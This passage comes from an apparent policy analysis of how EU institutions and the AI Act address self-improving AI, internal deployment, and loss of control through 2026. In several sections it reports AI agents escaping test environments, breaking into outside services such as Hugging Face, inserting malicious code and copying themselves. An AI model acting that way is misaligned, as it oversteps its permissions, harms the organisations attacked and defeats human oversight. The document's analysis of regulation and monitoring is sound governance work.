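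His most consequential mistake was to pass over the route to more advanced AI that people worry about most in 2026, in which existing models write the code and run the experiments for their successors. He mentioned in half a sentence that some experts thought "today's AI could be deployed to produce the next generation of AI", then set the idea aside because most experts saw fundamental limits to existing methods. He gave separate sections to quantum computers, simulated evolution, systems with biological components, and a digital copy of the brain, which would have to simulate about 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion connections. He also described a cycle in which AI and robots design and build better hardware for each other.

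The mistake matters because Boucher assumed that AGI had to come before any runaway process. But the scenario Chan and colleagues describe can begin with systems that are good at AI research and mediocre at many other things. A parliament that watched for human-like general intelligence, as the study implied it should, could miss the start of such a process.

He was also wrong about the history of the idea. He found utopian visions of runaway AI "conspicuous by their absence", although Good had wanted the ultraintelligent machine built because he thought human survival depended on it. But one of his briefer warnings has held up very well. He pointed out that people might come to rely on an AI for every decision if they knew it decided better than they did. This could happen without any conflict between people and machines, and Fortunato now describes a similar process among companies that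 give their agents more and more freedom.

### Why no instrument followed

Of the six documents, only the White Paper does not mention the possibility that AI could surpass people. The other five describe this scenario as a long-term possibility, an area of concern, a disputed opinion, a hypothesis or a speculation. None of the five led to a rule, a budget or an office to deal with it.

The lack of binding rules on self-improving AI was defensible. A measure against it in 2017 would probably have rested on what the EU court had called mere conjecture. Legislators also lacked a suitable tool. Liability law applies only when someone has suffered damage, product-safety law applies only to products, and an ethics checklist works only if a developer is willing to fill it in. An AI company's internal research may involve no damage, no product and no willing developer until something has gone wrong.

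Politics also favoured vague wording. Delvaux's recital had to get through a committee and then a vote of the whole Parliament, and the expert group's text had to satisfy 52 people with different employers and interests. In both cases, the easiest way to reach agreement was to mention the subject but remove the explanation of why it might be dangerous. Boucher wrote alone, so he could be more explicit, but his study did not commit anyone to anything.

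The weak evidence of those years does much less to excuse the failure to monitor AI. Parliament had asked the Commission, and a new agency if one was created, for annual reports on developments in robotics. The expert group had asked for regular assessments of long-term concerns. If the Commission had combined the two requests in 2019 and given the job to a few specialists, they could have reported on GPT-3 within a year. They would also have had a reason to ask developers each year how much of their AI research was done by AI, long before Anthropic began to publish its own figures.

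## The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four years after Boucher finished his study. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators had preferred. The Act never mentions AGI, superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, but developers of the most capable models now have to assess risks that include losing control of their models, and the Commission can fine those that don't. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is where a take-off would begin.

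### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 followed the White Paper closely. It banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones. A company's duties depended on the purpose it sold a system for. A language model has no single purpose, so the proposal had no rules for it. A software supplier that adapted such a model to sort job applications would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, although it had not trained the model and could not easily examine it.

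National governments began to discuss this gap before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested stating explicitly that general-purpose systems were outside the law unless someone gave them a high-risk purpose. France, which held the presidency next, moved towards including them. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the details for later. In June 2023, Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks.

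Two groups that disagree about runaway AI wanted such rules. The Future of Life Institute had asked for them since 2021. In April 2023, more than fifty researchers and organisations made a similar request because of present harms such as bias. This second group included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the attention given to existential risk.

Several companies resisted. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, as TIME later reported. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had argued that heavy obligations would hurt European firms trying to catch up with American ones. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

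The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have to document it, but only those with the most capable models would have to manage systemic risk. Developers could follow a code of practice to show that they complied. The code that the three governments had wanted thus became part of a law with fines. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is dated 13 June.

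The passages about control came from international texts. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists among the possible dangers models "making copies of themselves or ‘self-replicating’ or training other models". The G7 countries had used the same phrase in a code of conduct in October 2023. The recital also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", words that appear in the declaration that 28 countries and the EU issued at the British summit a few days after the G7 code. This probably made the passages easier to accept than Delvaux's 2016 recital, a forecast that members were asked to endorse before any government had signed it.

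### What counts as a systemic risk

A recital helps to interpret a law but creates no duties, so the dangers in recital 110 matter legally only if they meet the definition of systemic risk in Article 3. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model.

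Loss of control meets most of this definition. In 2024 a company could have argued that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable, but that argument became much harder to make after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations. The value-chain condition fits less well, because it better describes a flaw in a model built into thousands of products than a system that never leaves its developer's data centre.

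Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that total. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Since companies reserve chips for large training runs well in advance, the Commission should often hear about a model before its training ends.

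If software improves quickly, developers could train very capable models that fall below a threshold based on computing power. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train in 2026 would take less than 4 × 10^23 in 2029. The Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can change the threshold. It can also designate a less compute-intensive model as having systemic risk, but officials would first have to find out that the model exists.

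Article 55 sets four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duty to assess risk covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so a company must consider loss of control before it releases a model.

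### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. The Commission appointed independent experts to answer such questions in a code, which it published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. One of the chairs was Marietje Schaake, who as a member of Parliament in 2016 had wanted to delete Delvaux's warning about control and human survival.

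ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists four categories of risk that need particular attention under the Code: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. The Code names self-improvement and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI models as possible causes of a loss of control. Six years earlier, in 2019, the Commission's expert group had dropped recursive self-improvement from its final guidelines.

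Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the Code also treats the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk, which signatories must evaluate in the models the Act covers.

In its framework, each signatory defines levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and sets points during development when it will test the model again. ALLAI explains that the company then has to assess risk before each major decision, such as a large training run or a release. For example, a framework might allow a model that could do a month of AI research unsupervised only with extra safeguards. If a test halfway through training suggests that the model is close to this level, the Code allows the company to go on developing, using or selling the model only if the company judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, such as limits on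 what the model can access, and then assess the risk again.

This commitment to pause depends on a threshold that the company chooses and largely measures itself. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own thresholds, which shows how far two readings of the same evidence can differ. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can question a company's reading, but it would need the evidence to do so.

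Some of that evidence should come from the report that a signatory gives the AI Office before releasing a model. As Pistillo notes, the report must describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. This is the closest thing in EU rules to compulsory reporting on automated research. However, the required "high-level description" doesn't have to include figures that economists want, such as how much computing power the company uses to run research agents.

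The Code also requires outside experts to evaluate the model. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two exceptions, for a model that is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The exception for similar models depends partly on benchmark results, so during a take-off it could wrongly exempt a new model that scored like its predecessor on old tests but was much better at research.

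The Code gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Such breaches include a model copying itself out of its developer's systems. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July 2026. A five-day deadline starting that day would have expired on 25 July and would not have counted the week before OpenAI found out.

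The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to prove compliance another way. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

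### Models that never leave the laboratory

A company could finish training a model in March, set thousands of copies to work on its successor, and release the model in June or never. Gaps between training and release are common. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites a METR estimate that companies' best internal models are about two months ahead of public ones. In the accelerating case worked out earlier, software would be doubling in two months or less by the tenth doubling.

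If the company releases the model in June, its duties date from the model's development. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that these duties begin at "the start of its large pre-training run". If the company never releases the model, the Act may not apply to it. The same could be true of the three unreleased Anthropic models on which METR partly based its conclusion that progress had sped up.

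Pistillo argues that the Act can apply from March even if June never comes:

1. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with tools, permissions and a way to use them.
2. A company puts a system into service when it supplies it for first use, including for the company's "own use in the Union".
3. A model that does research has to run code and use chips, so in practice it works as part of a system.
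4. Recital 97 treats a company's own model as placed on the market once the company has built it into a system and put that system into service.
5. The rules for general-purpose models therefore apply to it, including those on systemic risk if it is capable enough.

The argument depends heavily on recital 97, and the EU's courts do not let a recital override an article. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A company could say this describes its research agents exactly. Recital 97 also exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect anyone's rights. That exemption helps a laboratory less, because it is hard to argue that research that produces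 its next commercial model is not essential to its products.

Location also makes the Act difficult to apply, since much of the leading companies' research takes place in California. Pistillo replies that the Act could still apply if staff in a European office used the system or its results. But a company could then avoid the rules by keeping its research agents away from its European staff, which would not make the agents safer.

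One of the two research exemptions in Article 2 covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for "scientific research and development". The Act does not define this term but contrasts it with product-oriented research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which has lighter rules for scientific work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model to study deception would be scientific, while using AI to get more work out of a company's chips would be product-oriented. He admits that project size is an imperfect test, because CERN's particle collider is enormous but still scientific. A general-purpose model that a company also plans to sell would not qualify in any case, since science is not its sole purpose.

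The other exemption covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo reads it as exempting the work that leads up to a model but not the use of a finished model to build the next one. That reading fits the Act's purpose better than the alternative, under which the Act could cover a simple program for office staff but not the same company's most capable research system. However, Pistillo calls the question open.

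Another dispute is whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to claim that a company had put an escaped agent into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could intervene once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

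The table shows how these positions apply to the work of a developer outside the EU.

| What the developer does | Whether the Act applies |
|---|---|
| Tries out new training methods | Probably not, because of the exemption for research before release |
| Trains a very large model and later sells it in the EU | Yes, with duties that reach back into the training |
| Uses an unreleased model for research, with staff in the EU | Yes on Pistillo's reading, but the definition in Article 3 gives the company a defence |
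| Does the same entirely outside the EU and never sells the model | Probably not |
| Tests agents that escape and harm EU customers | Yes according to the Commission, no according to Scannell |

Even the Commission's view would leave much of a take-off uncovered. Under that view, the Act can be enforced after an unreleased model has done damage in the EU, but a runaway process might do no damage until the systems were already very capable. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complain that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the Commission rejects this claim.

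Legislators could settle the matter with one sentence. California's law on advanced AI explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The EU can also change the Act much faster than it wrote it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which simplifies parts of the Act and bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, went from proposal to adoption in less than eight months.

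### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The higher amount applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

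A company might accept even a fine of that size if it expected a few months' lead to be worth more. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but this has little effect if the company has never released it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also claim to have shut down the offending model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators specify what safeguards they might require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. For an unreleased model, this would be more useful than a withdrawal order, if the Act applies to it.

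The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which may be the date of the announcement, since Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen discussed the requests on LinkedIn that weekend.

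One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests are not accusations, but incorrect or misleading answers can lead to fines. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of a model. The Commission is building secure test environments for these evaluations, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

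In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Soares also reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. If the Act required that report, it must cover at least some events during testing, which is hard to reconcile with Scannell's reading. No public account up to early December describes a fine, a restriction on a model or a formal finding that either company broke the law.

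Lack of staff may slow the next steps. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the whole AI Office employs about 125. METR needed eleven weeks to assess one cooperating company. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter because employees may be the only people able to tell a regulator that an unreleased model has taken over much of a company's research.

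Officials also need access to the models. After the American export-control order in June, the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos. An EU official admitted to the news agency AFP, in the article The New Indian Express carried, that this could happen again. The Commission can legally demand access for an evaluation, but that right is of little use while the US government forbids the company to grant access.

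## The European debate from 2023 to 2026

Negotiators were still writing the AI Act when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised the risk of human extinction in her State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She quoted a one-sentence statement, signed that May by Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Seven years earlier, members of Parliament had cut a similar warning from Delvaux's draft resolution on robots.

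Von der Leyen's proposals were less dramatic than the quotation. She wanted the AI Act finished quickly, offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers, and suggested an international panel of scientists to advise governments on AI, like the one that advises them on climate change. The UN General Assembly agreed to create such a panel in August 2025. The statement she quoted contained no explanation of how AI might cause extinction, so it did not commit her to any view of self-improvement.

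### From extinction to competition

By early 2025, European leaders were worrying more about falling behind. At an international AI summit in Paris that February, von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. US Vice-President JD Vance told the same summit that regulation should not "strangle" the industry.

The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive that month. According to GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*, the directive would have made technology companies pay for harm their AI systems caused. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, denied giving in to American pressure and said the aim was to encourage innovation and investment. Liability had been Parliament's first priority in its 2017 resolution. A revised directive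 on defective products, which national governments must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, but it compensates only individuals, so a company whose computers an AI agent broke into could not use it.

In May 2025, von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had seemed that AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. The Commission, she said, now expected this "already next year". In November, dozens of scientists asked her in an open letter to withdraw the claim because it relied on the marketing of American company heads instead of on research. Shrishak and Birhane made a similar complaint in their article on AI hype.

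The scientists had a good case. Moving a forecast forward by more than twenty years takes better evidence than the expectations of people who sell AI. The forecast also can't be tested, because "approach human reasoning" could describe a system that writes good code or one that matches a scientist's judgement. At the end of 2026, AI agents write a lot of good code but match a scientist's judgement much less often. For a demanding form of AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still gives the date that von der Leyen abandoned, assuming such AGI arrives this century.

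Von der Leyen argued that a seven-year budget should leave room for technologies nobody can foresee. That argument did not require a confident forecast about AI, because uncertainty supports it equally well. In her State of the Union speech that September, she presented AI mainly as a matter of European autonomy. "A European AI is essential for our future independence," she said, as quoted in Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*.

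### Advice that pointed in different directions

In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025), the policy research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations concluded that AGI in the near term was plausible enough to warrant attention. They reasoned mainly from trends in computing power, algorithms and test results, and from the obstacles that might interrupt those trends. Their conclusion is enough to justify preparation, since monitoring and emergency planning can be worth their cost even at low probabilities, but not enough to justify halting AI development.

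In November 2025, STOA issued a brief for members of the European Parliament on whether generative AI was reaching its limits. Members had reason to take the question seriously, because nobody knew whether recent trends in AI progress would continue. Evidence from the following year mostly counts against an early plateau. Epoch's index of AI capabilities kept rising at about its previous rate, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on well-specified tasks. However, a limit could still appear later, especially in open-ended research, where AI agents have done worst.

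The most urgent advice came in September 2026 from an independent group of economists, computer scientists and former politicians. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026) calls for "urgent and far-reaching action beginning this year". It lists loss of control among the threats, alongside AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks. It adds that even if AI turns out well, the wealth and political leverage it creates will by default concentrate outside Europe.

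The argument about wealth would hold even without runaway self-improvement, as long as AI became very valuable while American and Chinese companies controlled it. This may help explain the range of people on the strategy's expert council, which includes Margrethe Vestager, a former Commission vice-president, and Leo Varadkar, a former Irish prime minister. Another member, the economist Daron Acemoglu, estimated in 2024 that AI would add well under 1% to productivity over ten years. Bengio also sits on the council, but he helped write both the EU's Code of Practice and the September paper on automated research, so his support does not count as a separate warning.

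The two concerns can also lead to conflicting policies. If Europe wants more influence over AI, it has reason to build powerful models quickly, but each additional frontier developer makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach. European models could still help with safety if public evaluators had full access to them, which American companies may not grant for their own models.

### Access and hacking in the summer of 2026

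Access became urgent in June, when the American export-control order led Anthropic to turn off its two most advanced models for all customers. Days later, at the G7 summit in France, European leaders asked the US government to share such models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that diplomats discussed making some countries or companies "trusted partners", partly to let them use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Von der Leyen told the leaders that it was in both sides' interest for their citizens and companies to use the best models safely.

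She also compared AI to aviation, where companies test aircraft before they fly. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, she wanted G7 countries to share information and work through independent bodies that would evaluate models before they went on the market. But a model can do damage before it reaches the market, as happened in July when OpenAI agents taking part in a test attacked Hugging Face.

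The Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July. In August, the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities markets warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models could quickly find and exploit weaknesses in infrastructure that many firms share, as Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026) reports. They said disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasted several days or hit several institutions at once.

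Cyber risk got a practical response sooner than loss of control did because the institutions to deal with it already existed. Financial supervisors can examine a bank's defences, and an EU law on digital resilience lets them oversee important technology suppliers. Better defences would also hinder an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, but they would not slow the research that makes agents more capable.

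By late August, Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, was speaking directly about loss of control. She told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considered it one of the most serious security risks, according to Cakirtekin (2026). "I wouldn't say I'm afraid of it," she added, "but of course it is a risk that has been taken into account", referring to the AI Act, which requires developers to keep assessing risks. In 2019, the Commission's expert group had noted that many people thought such concerns unrealistic.

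### Von der Leyen's call to slow down

On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's essay, von der Leyen gave her annual speech to Parliament in Strasbourg. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* reports that she said models in development would allow hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and that adversaries would soon have them. She also warned of models that help to build more capable versions of themselves. She treated the incidents in which agents had escaped their test environments or inserted malicious code as early signs of worse to come.

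She then said that the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU that it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models" and "to pace the frontier". She argued that governments should be as clear about this as the people developing the technology.

Von der Leyen's "self-recursive" garbles the technical term, but her meaning was plain. No head of a European institution had made such a request before in this debate. Reports differed over how much she had asked for. The Reuters article that Business Standard published as *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) described her as backing calls for "a pause", while the headline of Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) used her own word. The difference matters because Amodei, who had called for slower progress, has since rejected a pause as infeasible.

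In 2025, scientists criticised von der Leyen for relying on company heads' statements, and in 2026 she relied on them openly. She had a better case the second time because she could point to real incidents and because chief executives who ask for limits on rapid progress are at least partly arguing against their companies' interests, while those who predict it are promoting their products. But she still presented the developers' view as her main reason for slowing down, when she could have asked them for the figures behind it.

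Von der Leyen's two dangers also call for different responses. If hostile states will soon have models that can break into almost anything, slowing American laboratories helps only if those states slow down too. Otherwise it gives them time to catch up, and Europe would need better defences quickly, probably with help from the most capable models. Runaway self-improvement is dangerous whoever starts it, which strengthens the case for slowing the leading developers. Von der Leyen could have called for both responses, but she would then have had to explain which models' development should slow and which models should be available to defenders.

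The steps she announced were modest. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), an official list of quotations and initiatives, includes two initiatives on the risks. The Commission would bring the main laboratories together to discuss how Europe could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". It would also "continue" to work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. In the speech she named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners.

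Both steps leave the speed of development to the companies. The Commission offered to support an industry effort, but did not propose its own limit or say what it would do if the effort failed. Its support could still be useful if it removed an obstacle. For example, competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so companies that wanted to slow down together might need assurance that the Commission would not treat their agreement as a cartel.

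Much of the rest of the passage was about using more AI. Von der Leyen promised initiatives in November for five sectors, including health, transport and advanced manufacturing, and more computing power for Europe. She thought Europe could succeed by applying AI even if others built the leading models. That approach is compatible with slowing self-improving models, since a hospital can improve cancer screening without an AI system that designs its own successor. In the official text of the speech, *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) called restarting the economy the EU's "number one priority".

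### The leaders' call at the United Nations

Five days later, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement as world leaders gathered at the United Nations in New York. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and its first 22 signatories. Most were heads of state or government, such as Carney, Germany's Friedrich Merz, Spain's Pedro Sánchez and Kenya's William Ruto. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission.

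The signatories declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
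3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The third request comes closest to preparing for a take-off. If governments agreed in advance what level of automated research would trigger a meeting, they wouldn't have to argue during an emergency about whether it was one. But someone has to notice that a company has crossed the threshold, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic crossed its own. The first request may also fall short, because testing a model before deployment may be too late if the company is already using it in its research.

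According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement also does not explicitly call for a slowdown, although von der Leyen had called for one the week before. The milder wording probably made it easier for others to sign.

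The missing signatories are a bigger weakness. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the first to sign, according to the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most of the leading developers work in the United States and China. Only eight of the EU's 27 national governments were on the first list, so von der Leyen's signature did not mean that the member states had agreed on a position.

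A new institution would take time to set up, even with broad support. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. If an AI agency were proposed in September 2026 and took as long, it would begin work in the spring of 2030.

### Objections from opposite sides

Responding on behalf of people who want governments to do more, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions" (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). His point is hard to dispute, since neither the speech nor the joint statement would oblige companies to change anything immediately.

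Just before the UN meetings, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reports. His opposition limits what Europe can achieve, because an American government that wants its companies to go faster can protect them from foreign pressure or restrict foreign access to their models. The journalist Una Hajdari raised this practical doubt in the title of her Euronews article, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), published the day after von der Leyen's speech.

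The EU cannot set the pace of research in California, but it has some influence there because its rules for products sold in Europe can change how companies work elsewhere. That influence is weakest in the case that matters most for a take-off, when a developer gains more from using a model in its own research than from selling it.

European industry and several governments disagree with Aguirre. They mostly accept that AI is risky but are more afraid of depending on foreign suppliers. They argue that a country without a leading AI company has little influence over how such companies behave, so it should pursue safety and investment together. The point about influence is reasonable, but a European laboratory trying to catch up would face the same pressure to cut its testing short as an American one trying to stay ahead.

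### What followed

The Commission had given no date for its meeting with the laboratories. If the meeting has taken place since, it has attracted little notice.

Some national governments were more specific. In October, Hungary circulated a paper that directly addressed loss of control. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that the paper proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of its model, and a team of independent evaluators with security clearance. The contact points would cost very little, but they could pass on only what the developer knew, and OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The evaluators would be more useful if they could look for problems before a company reported any.

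In a November letter, Finland and Estonia asked for EU-wide measures to deal with serious AI incidents. They also argued that Europe could still compete at the frontier if it secured enough capital and computing power.

They sent it shortly before 13 November, when the EU's national leaders held their first summit devoted to AI, in Dublin. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, urged the leaders to invest, and Hinton spoke about the dangers. Von der Leyen had said before the summit that they would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control, according to Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen*. Afterwards she called on Europe to speed up its use of AI. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026), an AFP article, describes leaders trying to protect society from AI's risks without falling behind American and Chinese competitors.

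InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that the leaders also discussed children's rights, elections, market power and cybersecurity. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, suggested that Europe use its experience with the AI Act to shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Cypriot newspaper Philenews noted that the summit ended without a complete and binding plan. Informal summits do not adopt formal conclusions, so nobody should have expected a decision on self-improving AI. The leaders could, however, have asked the Commission to prepare one.

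Three days after the summit, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its independent ethics panel, the European Group on Ethics, published *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of the Ethics Advice Mechanism. They argue that traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". They want stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, while lower-risk uses could advance more quickly.

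This is more workable than one speed limit for all AI, and automated AI research fits the stricter group well. An agent that runs experiments for days is highly autonomous, and if its successor copied itself elsewhere, that would be very hard to reverse. But the advisers' recommendation refers to "deployments", and a company could deny that using an unreleased model in its own laboratory counts as one. Regulators already face almost the same dispute over the AI Act.

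The advisers also urge the EU not to weaken existing legislation under outside pressure, and to build the capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies and countries that develop it. They want Europe to learn from near misses as well as accidents. For self-improving AI, a near miss might be an agent that tried to copy itself to an outside computer and failed. A duty to report only serious incidents might not cover such an event because it does no harm, even though it could be the best warning a regulator gets.

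On 1 December, the day after Amodei proposed legal speed limits in his second essay, EU ministers met in Brussels. Hungary's technology minister wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, citing Politico. France's minister wanted Europe to help shape safety rules, although France had not been among the first to sign the September statement. Germany had signed it, and its minister stressed that Europe needed to catch up in building advanced models.

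### Powers, staff and money

The table compares what European leaders said they wanted with what they had in place.

| Aim | In place by early December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Slow self-improving models | A promise to meet the laboratories | A target, a deadline and a way to enforce either |
| Evaluate models independently | Legal powers since August and a unit that began with 36 people | Reliable access to American models and clear authority over unreleased ones |
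| Respond to a loss of control | Companies' duty to report serious incidents | The agreed EU response that Finland and Estonia asked for |
| Create an international institution | A non-binding call | American and Chinese support, and agreed thresholds |
| Build European AI capacity | A special envoy and plans for seven gigafactories | Agreement on the next EU budget |

The EU can back some of this talk with action. It can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers, which most of the other signatories of the September statement cannot do. But lawmakers gave it these powers before von der Leyen called for a slowdown, and her speech added none. As head of the Commission, she could have proposed an amendment to cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

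The difference in money is much larger. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission is raising around €30 billion for the gigafactories and estimates that technological independence will take at least €500 billion. If an official costs about €135,000 a year, as assumed earlier, the 36 people who evaluate models cost about €5 million a year, and the gigafactory money is 6,000 times that. The comparison is crude, because data centres cost far more than staff, companies would provide part of the money, and disputes over the budget for 2028 to 2034 are holding up the plan. But supervision's share would still be tiny in a much fairer comparison.

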